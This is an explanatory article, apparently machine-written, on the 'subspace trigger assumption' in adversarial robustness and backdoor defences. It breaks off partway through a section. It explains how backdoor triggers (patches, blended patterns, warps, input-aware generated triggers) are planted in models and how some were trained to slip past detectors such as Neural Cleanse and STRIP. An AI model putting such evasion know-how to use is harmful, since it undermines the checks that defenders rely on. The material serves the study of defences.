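# Subspace trigger assumptions in adversarial robustness

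## Inputs as vectors, attacks as added vectors

Adversarial robustness research in machine learning studies whether a trained model keeps working when someone deliberately tampers with its inputs. Many results in the field assume that the tampering uses only some of the directions in which an input can change, and that those directions form a subspace, a flat set smaller than the whole space of inputs. The *subspace trigger assumption* is a version of this for models in which someone has planted a hidden behaviour. Under this assumption, every input change that triggers the behaviour lies along directions in which ordinary inputs hardly vary. Where that is true, a defender can block the attack by removing those directions from every input.

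A digital image is a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three if the image is in colour. Joining the rows into one list turns the grid into a vector, a point in R^D, where D is the number of entries. The set of all vectors a model can receive is its input space. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) gives D = 784 for MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits, and roughly 150,000 for the photographs of ImageNet.

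Sensor records become vectors in the same way. In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) study software that controls a mobile phone network using eight channels of measurements, such as data rates, error rates and signal strength. The controller receives the last 20 readings of each channel, so its input has 8 × 20 = 160 entries.

When inputs are vectors, an attack adds another vector to the input. The attacker takes a clean input x and submits x + δ, where δ has D entries, most of which may be zero. This also describes attacks that replace part of the input. If someone pastes a sticker over part of an image, δ is the new image minus the old one, so it depends on what the sticker covers. Uddin and colleagues also define their attacks as a difference, the degraded record minus the true one.

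### Budgets

Without a limit on δ, the attacker could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat, and the classifier would be right to change its label. Researchers therefore usually bound the size of δ and call the bound the attacker's budget, ε. Two measures of size are common. The l2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The l∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single entry.

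In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) limited perturbations of ImageNet images to an l2 norm of 2,000 in one set of experiments and an l∞ norm of 10 in another. The images themselves had average norms of about 50,000 and 250 respectively, so each limit was about 4% of the average. The paper describes the resulting changes as almost imperceptible.

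The two budgets still allow quite different attacks. Pixel values run from 0 to 255. With an l2 budget of 2,000, an attacker can change 61 entries from 0 to 255, which an l∞ budget of 10 rules out. With the l∞ budget, she can shift all 150,000 entries by 10, but that change has an l2 length of nearly 3,900, well over the l2 budget. A claim of robustness under one norm therefore does not extend to the other without further argument.

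Budgets also can't be compared directly across datasets. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked MNIST digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, under an l2 budget of 5. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, that budget moves each pixel by about 18% of its range. The ImageNet budget of 2,000, spread evenly, moves each entry by about 2% of its range.

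A norm bound limits how far an attacker can move an input in any direction, while a subspace restriction limits the directions and allows any distance. The two constraints are independent, and many results use both.

### Perturbations and triggers

Two rather different attacks share the form x + δ, and the difference lies in what the attacker controls.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to one input, chosen at test time, that makes a model err even though no one tampered with its training. The attacker searching for δ may know all the model's parameters or may only be able to send it queries and observe its outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies this as an evasion attack, which requires control only over the data a deployed model receives.

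A backdoor is hidden behaviour that somebody plants in a model before deployment, and the trigger is the input change that activates it. The attacker first corrupts the model, and later she or an accomplice presents the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues classify backdoor poisoning as the only attack in the literature that requires control of both training and testing data. They add that an attacker who controls the training code can also plant a backdoor, particularly when the model's owner has outsourced the training. In their glossary, the trigger must also be rare in normal operation. If it often appeared by accident, the model would keep failing and its users would become suspicious.

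*PolicyGuard* (2026) defines a backdoored controller as one that acts so as to fail when the trigger is present and otherwise acts like a well-trained controller. For triggers embedded directly in the input, two vectors specify the change. A mask determines which entries change, and a pattern determines the values placed there.

The most important case below comes from *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). An attacker publishes a trained controller for others to download. The user lacks the resources to retrain it but can run it for a while in an environment without triggers, much as a buyer who distrusts a self-driving car's software might test it on a closed track. Good performance there is weak evidence that the controller is safe, because the attacker has built it to behave optimally on every input that arises without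 triggers.

An evasion attacker targets a model that has no backdoor and has to find directions that happen to work, which depend on the training data and the resulting model. A backdoor attacker picks the direction first and then trains the model to respond to it. So an experiment showing that evasion attacks concentrate in a few directions is not, by itself, evidence about where a backdoor attacker will put a trigger.

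Size differs too, since a trigger need not be small. In an experiment by Bharti and colleagues on the Atari game Boxing, the controller's input is a vector of 32 bytes from the simulator's memory, and the trigger sets one byte to 255, the largest value a byte can hold. In another, on Breakout, the input is a stack of four 84 × 84 images (28,224 entries), and the trigger is a 6 × 6 pixel square in the top left of the playing area that a person looking at the screen would see.

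### Subspaces and projection

A subspace of R^D is the set of all weighted sums of some chosen vectors. One nonzero vector generates a line through the origin, and two generate a plane unless they point along the same line. In general, the dimension d of the subspace is the number of linearly independent vectors among those chosen. Two vectors are orthogonal when their dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, is zero. The orthogonal complement of a subspace E, written E⊥, contains every vector orthogonal to all of E. If E has dimension d, then E⊥ is a subspace of dimension D − d.

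Every vector splits in exactly one way into a part in E and a part in E⊥. Projecting onto E means keeping the part in E and dropping the rest. If u₁, …, u_d are mutually orthogonal directions of length 1 that generate E, then

Proj_E(x) = (u₁·x)u₁ + … + (u_d·x)u_d.

Each dot product measures how far x extends along one direction, and the sum puts those pieces back together.

Projection is linear, meaning that the projection of a sum is the sum of the projections:

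Proj_E(x + δ) = Proj_E(x) + Proj_E(δ).

If δ lies entirely in E⊥, the last term is zero, and the model receives the same input as it would without an attack, however long δ is. Any part of δ that lies in E reaches the model unchanged.

### Directions ordered by variance

Defenders usually use principal component analysis to choose the subspace to project onto. It finds the directions along which a set of clean inputs varies most.

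Subtracting the average input from every clean input centres the data on zero. The covariance matrix Σ is then the D × D matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the average product of input entries i and j. Its diagonal holds the variance of each input entry, and the other positions show which input entries rise and fall together.

An eigenvector of Σ is a direction u that the matrix only scales, Σu = λu, and its eigenvalue λ equals the variance of the data along u. Because Σ is a covariance matrix, it has D mutually orthogonal eigenvectors, which we order from greatest variance to least, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_D. The first d span what Bharti and colleagues call the safe subspace E, and the remaining D − d span E⊥.

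An example with D = 3 shows all of this at once. Take four clean points:

(3, 1, 0), (1, 3, 0), (−3, −1, 0), (−1, −3, 0).

Their average is zero, and the third coordinate never changes. The first two coordinates each have variance 5, and their average product is 3. The eigenvalues come out as

- 8, along (1, 1, 0)/√2,
- 2, along (1, −1, 0)/√2,
- 0, along (0, 0, 1).

With d = 2, the safe subspace is the flat plane in which the third coordinate is zero, and E⊥ is the vertical line.

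If an attacker adds δ = (0, 0, 4) to the point (3, 1, 0), the model would receive (3, 1, 4). Projection onto the plane sets the third coordinate back to zero and recovers the original point. It would also completely remove a δ of (0, 0, 4000). But if the attacker adds (2, 0, 4), projection returns (5, 1, 0), and the shift of 2 within the plane remains. Projection also leaves the point (6, −6, 0) unchanged, because it lies in the plane, even though it is far from every clean point.

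The choice of d also matters. If the defender keeps only the first direction, (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0) both project to (2, 2, 0), and the model can no longer distinguish them, with or without an attack. Each of the four clean points moves by a squared distance of 2, which is the eigenvalue of the discarded clean direction. In general, the average squared distance that projection moves clean points is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues.

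The flat third coordinate has a counterpart in the Boxing experiment, where the byte that the attackers used is always zero in clean play. The clean data therefore have no variance in that direction. In most data, the trailing eigenvalues are small but not zero. Uddin and colleagues, for example, expect their network measurements to lie close to a low-dimensional subspace because the channels are correlated.

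They also take two practical steps that were not needed in the three-dimensional example. The true average is unknown, so they estimate it from clean records and subtract the estimate. They also rescale every entry to unit variance beforehand, because otherwise the choice of units, such as megabits per second for one channel and decibels for another, would affect which directions vary most. They find the directions by applying the singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, to the centred records, which gives the same result as taking the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix.

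### Terms from reinforcement learning

Unlike an image classifier, which gives one answer per input, the controllers in the backdoor work act repeatedly. They are trained with reinforcement learning, which works by trial and reward. The program that acts is called the agent. At each step t, it receives a state s_t, treated here as a vector in R^D, and chooses an action using its policy π, a rule that maps states to actions or to probabilities of actions. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward.

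Rewards that arrive later count for less. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much less, and the value of a policy is the expected discounted total:

V^π = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …].

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the value cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. This ratio is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that significantly affect the value, and it also appears in the guarantees for defences.

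In the attack that Bharti and colleagues define, the trigger alters only what the agent receives. The agent chooses its action from s_t + δ, while the environment continues from the true state s_t. The attacker can choose δ based on everything that has happened so far. The trigger can do harm only by causing the agent to choose bad actions, and the harm may come later. In their toy example, the agent starts in a state with two actions. Moving left gives no immediate reward but leads to a total of γ/(1 − γ), or 99 when γ = 0.99. Moving right gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. A single trigger at the first step sends the agent right, and the value drops from 99 to 1 even though the reward on that step is higher than it would have been without the attack. A defence for controllers therefore has to protect value, not just reduce the number of wrong actions.

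### Where the subject comes from

Subspaces entered this literature through experiments on image classifiers and through a proof about backdoor defences. Researchers ran the experiments to find out how many directions attacks use. In 2016 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that a single fixed vector, called a universal perturbation, could change the predicted label of most natural images. In 2017 Tramèr and colleagues counted mutually orthogonal attack directions and found an average of about 25 that fooled both classifiers in a pair trained to recognise digits. In 2022 Bharti and colleagues named the subspace trigger assumption and used it to prove a guarantee for a defence against backdoors.

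## Four things "the attack lies in a subspace" can mean

The phrase "the attack lies in a subspace" covers at least four claims, which differ in what they quantify over and in who or what picks the subspace V. For example, it can be applied to universal perturbations, where it is a finding about which attacks work, and to the triggers that Bharti and colleagues assume, where it is a restriction on which attacks anyone will try.

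### The claims and their quantifiers

Under the *restricted attacker* claim, V is given in advance and every change δ that the attacker can make lies in V. The claim leaves open whether any of those changes works. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical model with 500 input entries, of which an attacker can modify only 50, perhaps because some kinds of input are easier to access. V is then the span of those 50 coordinates.

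The *sufficient subspace* claim is that some V of small dimension k exists such that, for a large share of inputs x, at least one δ in V within the budget ε makes the model err. Dohmatob and colleagues turn this into a number for models with two classes. They define the fooling rate of a subspace as

FR(V; ε) = P(X + v crosses the decision boundary for some v in V with ‖v‖₂ ≤ ε),

where X ranges over the inputs that start on the side under attack. In this case the attacker picks V, and she can use anything she knows about the model to do it. Other successful attacks may lie elsewhere. A universal perturbation makes a one-dimensional V sufficient, though the claim with k = 1 is a little weaker than universality, because on a line the attacker can still choose a different sign and length for each input.

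The *containing subspace* claim is instead that every attack an unrestricted attacker finds lies in V. Depending on the order of the quantifiers, this means either that each input x has its own V_x containing the attacks on x, or that one V contains the attacks on all inputs. The per-input version is trivial if the experimenter finds only one attack per input, since a single vector always lies on a line. More generally, any n attacks fit in n dimensions, so the claim is nontrivial only if V has far fewer dimensions than there are attacks.

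The claim also cannot be true of every successful attack. If x + δ lies clearly on the wrong side of the decision boundary, so does every point in a small ball around it, and the perturbations that reach those points span all D dimensions. So the claim must be about the attacks that some procedure returns, such as the shortest ones.

Godfrey and colleagues call this the opposite of their own question and mention a consistent finding from earlier work on it. When clean data lie on a curved surface in the input space, attacks on a point tend to lie in the normal space, the directions perpendicular to the surface at that point. The normal space is a per-input V_x, and its dimension is usually large because it equals D minus the dimension of the surface.

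The *complement trigger* claim is the subspace trigger assumption itself: for every history of states, the trigger lies in E⊥. Here the clean data determine the subspace, so it doesn't depend on the model the attacker has trained. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) adopts the restriction almost word for word, and it is a premise in both papers.

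Under the complement trigger claim, the attack can still be high-dimensional. Uddin and colleagues keep d = 20 of their 160 directions, which leaves the attacker 140. The ImageNet classifier in Godfrey and colleagues' experiments takes inputs with 3 × 224² = 150,528 entries, so a defender who kept 1,000 directions would leave 149,528. Suppose that data in R^1000 vary only in the first two coordinates, and that a backdoored model misbehaves whenever the vector of the other 998 coordinates is longer than 1. The attacker can then use a new direction every time, and her triggers can span all 998 dimensions without violating the assumption.

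### What follows from what

A complement trigger is a restricted attack with V = E⊥. If one V contains all the attacks that an unrestricted attacker finds, that V is also sufficient for every input on which she could fool the classifier. Apart from these two links, the claims are logically independent, and linear classifiers in three dimensions are enough to show most of this independence.

The four clean points are again (3, 1, 0), (1, 3, 0), (−3, −1, 0) and (−1, −3, 0), and E is the plane of the first two coordinates. A linear classifier computes a score w·x and classifies x by the sign of that score. Classifier A has weights w = (1, 0, 0), and classifier B has weights w = (1, 0, 10). The third coordinate is zero in all clean data, so both classifiers give the scores 3, 1, −3 and −1, and testing on clean inputs cannot distinguish them.

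The shortest change that brings x to the boundary runs along w:

δ = −(w·x / ‖w‖₂²) w.

Any step beyond that flips the answer. For the point (3, 1, 0) this gives

- for A, δ = (−3, 0, 0), with length 3, entirely inside E;
- for B, δ = −(3/101)(1, 0, 10) ≈ (−0.03, 0, −0.30), with length about 0.3, almost entirely in E⊥.

For each classifier, the shortest attacks on all four points lie on one line, so each has a one-dimensional subspace that is both containing and sufficient. But projecting inputs onto E stops the shortest attack on B and has no effect on the one on A. Even clear experimental evidence that attacks concentrate in a few directions is therefore not enough to predict whether projection onto E will remove them. A defender also needs to know how those directions lie relative to the data.

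The converse also fails. If an attacker of classifier A can change only the third coordinate, all her attacks lie in E⊥, but w·δ = 0, so she cannot change the classifier's output at any budget. Dohmatob and colleagues point out more generally that an attacker whose subspace V is orthogonal to the model's gradient gets no closer to the boundary. This is exact for a linear classifier and holds for other models when the perturbation is small enough that the gradient keeps its direction.

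Against classifier B, the same attacker needs a change of just over 0.3 in the third coordinate, hardly more than the shortest attack. The line along that coordinate is therefore sufficient, even though it doesn't contain the shortest attacks. The two claims differ more for a classifier that answers "positive" inside a ball of radius r around the origin of R^D and "negative" outside it. Adding any fixed vector longer than 2r moves every point of the ball outside it, so one direction is sufficient for all of them. But the shortest attack on an input x points along x itself. If the inputs point in all directions, so do the shortest attacks, and no subspace smaller than R^D contains them all.

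An attack can also move an input off the data surface without entering E⊥. Suppose that clean inputs lie on the unit circle in the plane of the first two coordinates. They vary equally along both, so E is the whole plane. Changing (1, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 0) moves the input perpendicular to the circle, which is the normal-space pattern that Godfrey and colleagues describe, but the change lies entirely in E. So on curved data, evidence that attacks leave the surface does not support the subspace trigger assumption.

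These examples show only what is logically possible. To find out which case a trained network resembles, researchers remove candidate directions and attack the network again.

### The E⊥ energy fraction

Attacks rarely fall exactly in E or exactly in E⊥, so it helps to have a measure of how far the assumption holds for a given change. Uddin and colleagues define the E⊥ energy fraction

η(δ) = ‖Proj_E⊥(δ)‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂,

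which runs from 0 to 1. The subspace trigger assumption holds for δ exactly when η = 1. In the example above, η = 0 for the shortest attack on classifier A and η = 10/√101 ≈ 0.995 for the one on B. The Boxing trigger has η = 1, because it changes only a byte that is always zero in clean play.

The name is slightly misleading because energy in signal processing means squared length, while η is a ratio of plain lengths. The parts of δ in E and E⊥ are at right angles, so by Pythagoras the part in E has √(1 − η²) of the length of δ, not 1 − η. For four attacks that degrade network measurements, Uddin and colleagues found η of 0.360, 0.452, 0.674 and 0.985. Projecting these attacks onto E would leave about 93%, 89%, 74% and 17% of their length, so the attack with η = 0.674 would become about a quarter shorter, not two thirds.

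η also ignores how long the trigger is. The part that reaches the model has length ‖δ‖₂√(1 − η²), so an attacker with no tight budget can make it as large as she likes at any η below 1. A trigger as long as the one in Boxing, 255, would leave a part of length 44 in E even at η = 0.985.

η also depends on the defender's choice of d. In the four-point data, the change (1, −1, 0) has η = 0 if the defender keeps two directions and η = 1 if she keeps one. She can raise η by discarding more directions, but she then loses more information about clean inputs.

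It also matters whether an experimenter measured η or imposed it. Uddin and colleagues imposed it in their main experiments by projecting each change onto E⊥ before adding it to the input. Those experiments test what happens if the assumption is true, so they are not evidence that attackers would choose triggers that satisfy it.

### Fixed patches

The simplest image trigger is a patch, a small pattern that the attacker pastes over the same pixels each time. In the mask notation of *PolicyGuard*, let m be 1 on the covered entries and 0 elsewhere, let Δ hold the pattern, and let ∘ mean multiplication entry by entry. The attacker replaces the clean input s with (1 − m)∘s + m∘Δ. Subtracting s gives the change

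δ = m∘(Δ − s).

δ is zero wherever m is zero, so if the patch covers q entries, δ lies in the q-dimensional subspace spanned by those coordinate axes for every image. The square in Breakout covers 36 pixels per frame, so its subspace has at most 144 dimensions out of 28,224.

Whether that subspace lies in E⊥ depends on the clean images. If a covered pixel never changes in clean data, its axis is orthogonal to every direction of positive variance. If the defender keeps only directions of positive variance, the axis lies in E⊥, and a patch that covers only constant pixels has η = 1.

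Conversely, if the change lies in E⊥ for every clean image, then every retained direction is zero on the covered entries. Let u be a retained direction, and let u_m be u with its uncovered entries set to zero. The changes for two clean images s and s′ differ by m∘(s′ − s). Both changes are orthogonal to u, so their difference is too, which means u_m·(s′ − s) = 0 for every pair. The clean data therefore have no variance along u_m. But u is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix with positive variance, so it is orthogonal to every direction without variance, and u·u_m = 0. This product is the sum of the squares of u's covered entries, so they are all zero.

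A patch satisfies the assumption on all clean images only if every retained direction is zero on the pixels the patch covers. If the defender discards only directions of zero variance, those pixels must have the same values in every clean image. If she also discards directions with a little variance, the pixels can vary between clean images, but only along the discarded directions.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced backdoored networks, contains an example of each kind. Gu et al. put a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner of MNIST digits. They checked that this corner is dark in all the clean images to avoid setting off the backdoor by accident, and the check also establishes that η = 1. With the single pixel, they trained a network for each of the 90 ways to turn one digit into another. In every network, at most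 0.09% of triggered images failed to get the attacker's label, and the error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without the backdoor.

For traffic signs, Gu and colleagues used stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Signs appear at various scales and angles in the photographs, which were taken from a car, so the sticker covers different pixels in different photographs. There is no reason to expect clean images to be constant at any of these pixels. A subspace that contains all the changes has to include every pixel that the sticker ever covers, and the changes will not in general lie in E⊥. The backdoor still worked, and the model classified between 90% and 94% of the triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, depending on the sticker.

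An attacker wants a trigger that seldom occurs by accident. Constant pixels are convenient for this, but a rare combination of ordinary values also works. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) studies such in-distribution triggers, for instance a missing tile in Breakout. Some attacks have no δ at all. *PolicyGuard* describes attacks in which a rival agent triggers the backdoor through its actions in the game. The victim observes the environment's true state, so there is no added vector to project away.

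### Blended patterns

Instead of covering part of an image, an attacker can mix a faint pattern into all of it. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, credit Chen and colleagues with introducing this in 2017. The formula for a patch still applies, with a mask that equals a small constant α everywhere:

δ = α(Δ − s).

The change now affects every pixel and depends on the image, because blending fades the original as well as adding the pattern. We write s̄ for the average clean image and s = s̄ + z, and assume for simplicity that clean images have no variance outside E, so z lies in E. Then δ = α(Δ − s̄) − αz. Over all images, the changes still fit in at most d + 1 dimensions, those of E plus one for the pattern.

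The changes a blended trigger makes to clean images do not lie in E⊥, because their component in E is α(Proj_E(Δ − s̄) − z), which is zero for at most one clean image. So the assumption fails even if the trigger pattern, measured from the average image, lies wholly in E⊥.

In that case, the failure may be harmless. After the defender projects the centred input and adds the average back, the model receives s̄ + (1 − α)z. With α = 0.2, this is the original image with a fifth less contrast and no trace of the pattern. The fading counts as part of the trigger when η is calculated, but an attacker is unlikely to rely on it because clean photographs also vary in contrast. A value of η below 1 therefore shows that part of the trigger survives the projection, but whether the backdoor still fires depends on how the model responds to that part.

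### Warps

Nguyen and Tran's trigger warps the image slightly instead of adding a pattern. They draw random displacements for a coarse grid of points (4 × 4 in their experiments), interpolate them smoothly over the image, and clip them at the borders. Each pixel of the new image takes its value from a slightly displaced position in the original. The attacker uses the same displacement field for every image.

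If the position falls between pixels, its value is a weighted average of the neighbouring ones. The weights depend on the field and not on the image, so the warp is a fixed matrix A, and

δ = (A − I)s,

where I is the identity matrix. The attacker has made one choice, but the change is a different vector for each image. It is zero where the image is flat and large at edges.

For example, a warp might shift a row of n pixels by half a pixel, replacing each pixel except the last with the average of itself and its right-hand neighbour. The change at each of those pixels is (s_{i+1} − s_i)/2. These changes are all zero only if the row is uniform, so the changes over all possible rows span n − 1 dimensions. If the clean images lie in a d-dimensional subspace, the changes span at most d dimensions, because the change (A − I)s is linear in s. Otherwise, the warp itself does not confine the changes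 to a small subspace.

The complement trigger claim holds only if the warped and clean images have exactly the same projection onto E. That seems unlikely, because the warp moves the outlines of objects, and E has to represent those outlines for the classifier to work. But some of the change probably falls in E⊥, because differences between neighbouring pixels emphasise fine detail, where photographs have little variance. The geometry alone therefore doesn't determine η.

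On four datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and celebrity faces), the attacked models gave between 98.8% and 99.9% of warped images the attacker's label. The experimenters also told forty people how each attack works, then asked them to judge whether traffic-sign images were genuine. They were wrong 28% of the time for the warp, compared with at most 7.7% for four earlier kinds of trigger.

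Nguyen and Tran also tested the backdoored networks against existing defences. For each label, Neural Cleanse, the best known of these, searches for a small mask and pattern that send every clean image to that label. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that this amounts to looking for the smallest adversarial patch, on the unstated intuition that only a large patch can fool a model without a backdoor. In subspace terms, Neural Cleanse looks for a sufficient subspace spanned by a few pixel axes. It found nothing suspicious in the warp networks on any of the four datasets.

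Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, never left clean accuracy much above the attack's success rate. STRIP mixes the incoming image with others and flags it if the prediction doesn't change. Mixing destroys the warp, so predictions for triggered images varied as much as those for clean ones. A test for a spectral signature compared 5,000 clean and 1,172 warped CIFAR-10 images along the top direction of variation in the network's internal representation, and the two groups overlapped completely. However, this test examines internal activations, so it doesn't directly show where the change lies in the input space.

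The warp passed Neural Cleanse only because of an extra step in training. Besides warped images with the attacker's label, the attacker trained the network on images with a randomly altered warp and their correct labels. Without that step, Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor and recovered a pattern of scattered dots. The network had learned pixel-level artefacts of the warp, so a few pixels were enough to trigger the backdoor even though the attacker's changes were spread over the whole image. A sufficient subspace that does not contain the attack can therefore occur in practice.

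### Triggers generated for each input

Attackers can also vary the trigger on purpose. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes drawing each trigger from a preset distribution or producing it with a generator network that the attacker trains together with the target model. If a patch can appear in several places, the containing subspace grows to include the pixels in all of those places, but no others.

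Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, had the generator look at the image first. One network produces a mask m(s) and another a pattern p(s), so the change is

δ(s) = m(s)∘(p(s) − s),

and both the location and the content depend on the image. Two conditions keep the triggers apart. The distance between the triggers for any two images must exceed a fixed multiple of the distance between the images. And a trigger made for one image must not work on another, which the attacker enforces in training by pasting triggers onto the wrong images and keeping the correct labels.

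The distance condition rules out using the same trigger for every image. It does not force the triggers to fill many dimensions, since the triggers for a finite set of images could be well-separated points on a single line. But if the generator is continuous and the clean images fill a d-dimensional region, the condition requires at least d dimensions, because a continuous map from that region into fewer dimensions would give two images the same trigger. The paper does not report how many dimensions its triggers occupy.

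On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, at least 99.3% of images with their own trigger got the attacker's label, while between 88% and 97% of images with another image's trigger still got the correct label. Neural Cleanse, Fine-Pruning and STRIP also failed against this attack. When Nguyen and Tran left out the training on mismatched triggers, each trigger worked on nearly every image, and Neural Cleanse gave the CIFAR-10 network an anomaly score of 9.43, above its alarm threshold of 2. Neural Cleanse therefore failed against the original attack because no single trigger worked on every image.

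None of these defences projects the input onto a safe subspace, so their failure leaves the complement trigger claim untested. The closest thing to a test is Nguyen and Tran's experiment with smoothing triggered CIFAR-10 images. Smoothing is not a projection onto E, but both suppress fine detail in photographs, whose high-variance directions are mostly smooth. A 3 × 3 filter reduced accuracy on clean images from 95% to 69%, but the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time.

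In a second version of the attack, the attacker's label is always the class after the true one, so the network has to recognise the object and notice the trigger. After the same smoothing, it gave that label to 67% of triggered images and the correct label to 68% of clean ones. This is evidence against the possibility that the network simply gave blurred images the attacker's label regardless of the trigger. If smoothing had erased the triggers, the network would mostly have given triggered images their true labels. A good part of these triggers therefore probably lies in smooth directions, which a defender's E would most likely include.

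## How many dimensions an attacker of an image classifier needs

An attacker who can change an image only along some directions usually has to make a larger change than one who can use all of them. For a linear classifier, we can calculate how much larger, and the same calculation predicts quite well the change needed to attack a deep network when the directions are random. An attacker who uses some knowledge of the model to choose the directions needs far fewer of them.

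### The scaling law

Take a linear classifier with the score w·x + b. A change δ moves the score by w·δ. Suppose the attacker can change only k of the D entries, so that V is the span of k coordinate axes, and write w_V for the list of the k weights on those entries. How far she can move the score depends on which norm limits her:

- With an l∞ budget of ε, she moves each of her entries by ε in whichever direction helps, and the score moves by ε times the sum of the |w_i| in w_V.
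- With an l2 budget, her best change points along w_V, and the score moves by ε times the length of w_V.
- With an l1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, she spends everything on the entry with the largest weight, and the score moves by ε times that weight.

In all of these cases, the largest value of w·δ under an lp budget of ε is ε‖w_V‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and ‖v‖_q = (Σ|v_i|^q)^(1/q). The attack on x can therefore reach the boundary exactly when |w·x + b| ≤ ε‖w_V‖_q.

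Now let the k entries be a random selection. Each weight has a chance of k/D of being among them, so the average of ‖w_V‖_q^q is exactly (k/D)‖w‖_q^q. Godfrey and colleagues take the q-th root and replace the random quantity with its typical value, which gives

‖w_V‖_q ≈ (k/D)^(1/q) ‖w‖_q.

Success then depends on the budget and the dimension only through the product ε(k/D)^(1/q).

For an l∞ budget, q = 1, so an attacker who can change only 10% of the pixels needs 10 times the budget of one who can change them all. For an l2 budget, q = 2, and she needs √10, or about 3.2, times as much. With 1% of the pixels, the factors are 100 for l∞ and 10 for l2. Losing pixels raises the required budget more under l∞ because that budget limits each pixel separately, so she can't use the lost pixels' share on the remaining ones, as she can under l2.

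Taking the root is safe only if many weights matter. If w = (1, 0, …, 0), an attacker who can change only a random 10% of the entries has a one in ten chance of controlling the only useful one, in which case she needs no extra budget. Otherwise she can't succeed at any budget, so no single multiple of the budget describes the effect of the restriction.

### Tests on trained networks

Godfrey and colleagues tested the law on a small convolutional network for MNIST and on one larger network each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they drew a new random set of k entries and ran 16 steps of projected gradient descent. This standard attack repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most increases the model's error, and scales the change back whenever it exceeds the budget. They tried 32 budgets and 32 values of k on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 8 of each on ImageNet, where they used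 10,000 images.

They measure success as the share of images that the model gets wrong after the attack. This includes images it gets wrong without an attack, about 27% on ImageNet, so the curves start at that level rather than at zero.

Each value of k gives a curve of attack success against budget. When Godfrey and colleagues multiplied the budgets by k/D for l∞, or by √(k/D) for l2, the curves for different k almost coincided on all three datasets. They got similar results on MNIST with an l2 budget when they drew subspaces uniformly at random instead of picking pixels. A tester can therefore estimate the risk from someone who can alter 50 of a model's 500 inputs by attacking all 500 with a tenth of the l∞ budget. This assumes that the 50 inputs matter about as much as the rest, which is true on average if they are chosen at random but may not be true of the inputs a real attacker can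 alter.

They also report that success drops significantly only when k falls below about 10% of D. If the law holds, that threshold must depend on the budget. With an l∞ budget ten times as large, it would fall to 1%. But the range of pixel values limits the budget. If an unrestricted attack has to move every pixel by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker with 1% of the pixels has to move each by the whole range, and one with fewer pixels can't compensate by moving them further.

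The law fails at p = 1, where q is infinite and the exponent 1/q is zero, so the formula would make k irrelevant. In fact k matters, because the attacker needs the largest weight among her k entries, which is somewhat smaller than the largest of all D. Assuming normally distributed weights, Godfrey and colleagues estimate from the ratio of the two that an attacker with 78 of the 784 MNIST pixels would need about 1.3 times the budget needed with all 784, and one with 8 pixels about twice. In the MNIST experiment, this correction worked fairly well for the smallest subspaces but was too strong for medium-sized ones. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, success sometimes fell as the budget rose, which should not happen with a good attack. Godfrey and colleagues suspect that their procedure was not finding the best l1 changes.

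### The same law as a distance

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard had already proved the l2 case in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), as a statement about distances instead of success rates. They call the worst perturbation within a random subspace semi-random noise, because the attacker chooses the direction but not the subspace. If the subspace has dimension k, the shortest successful perturbation in it is about √(D/k) times as long as the shortest one overall, up to constants near 1 and a correction that depends on k. Setting k = D gives the ordinary attack, and k = 1 gives random noise, which for an ImageNet photograph has to be roughly 388 times as long as the best attack. This is why a classifier can tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail under a tiny adversarial change.

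The proof requires the decision boundary to have little curvature. A reviewer for the NeurIPS conference asked how anyone would know the curvature for classifiers in general. Fawzi and colleagues offer indirect evidence. Their formula gave accurate estimates for several deep networks, which suggests that the boundaries near real images are fairly flat.

These factors also give a first estimate of how well projection can defend against ordinary adversarial perturbations. A defender who projects every input onto d directions limits the attacker to k = d. If those directions were unrelated to the model's gradient, keeping 1,000 of ImageNet's 150,528 would force the attacker to use about 12 times the l2 budget. The real factor is probably smaller, because a safe subspace has to contain the directions that the classifier uses to tell classes apart, and so is likely to hold more of the gradient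 than a random subspace of the same size.

### Viable subspaces

For a subspace that is not random, the important quantity is how much of the gradient lies in it. Let f be the score of a two-class model, positive on the side under attack, and let g(x) = ∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ be the gradient scaled to length 1. Dohmatob and colleagues call a subspace V *adversarially viable* with parameters α and ρ if

‖Proj_V(g(X))‖₂ ≥ α with probability at least 1 − ρ,

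where X is a random input on that side. In other words, for all but a share ρ of the inputs, V holds at least a fraction α of the gradient's length.

The reason for this definition is the first-order expansion of the score,

f(x + δ) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ + remainder.

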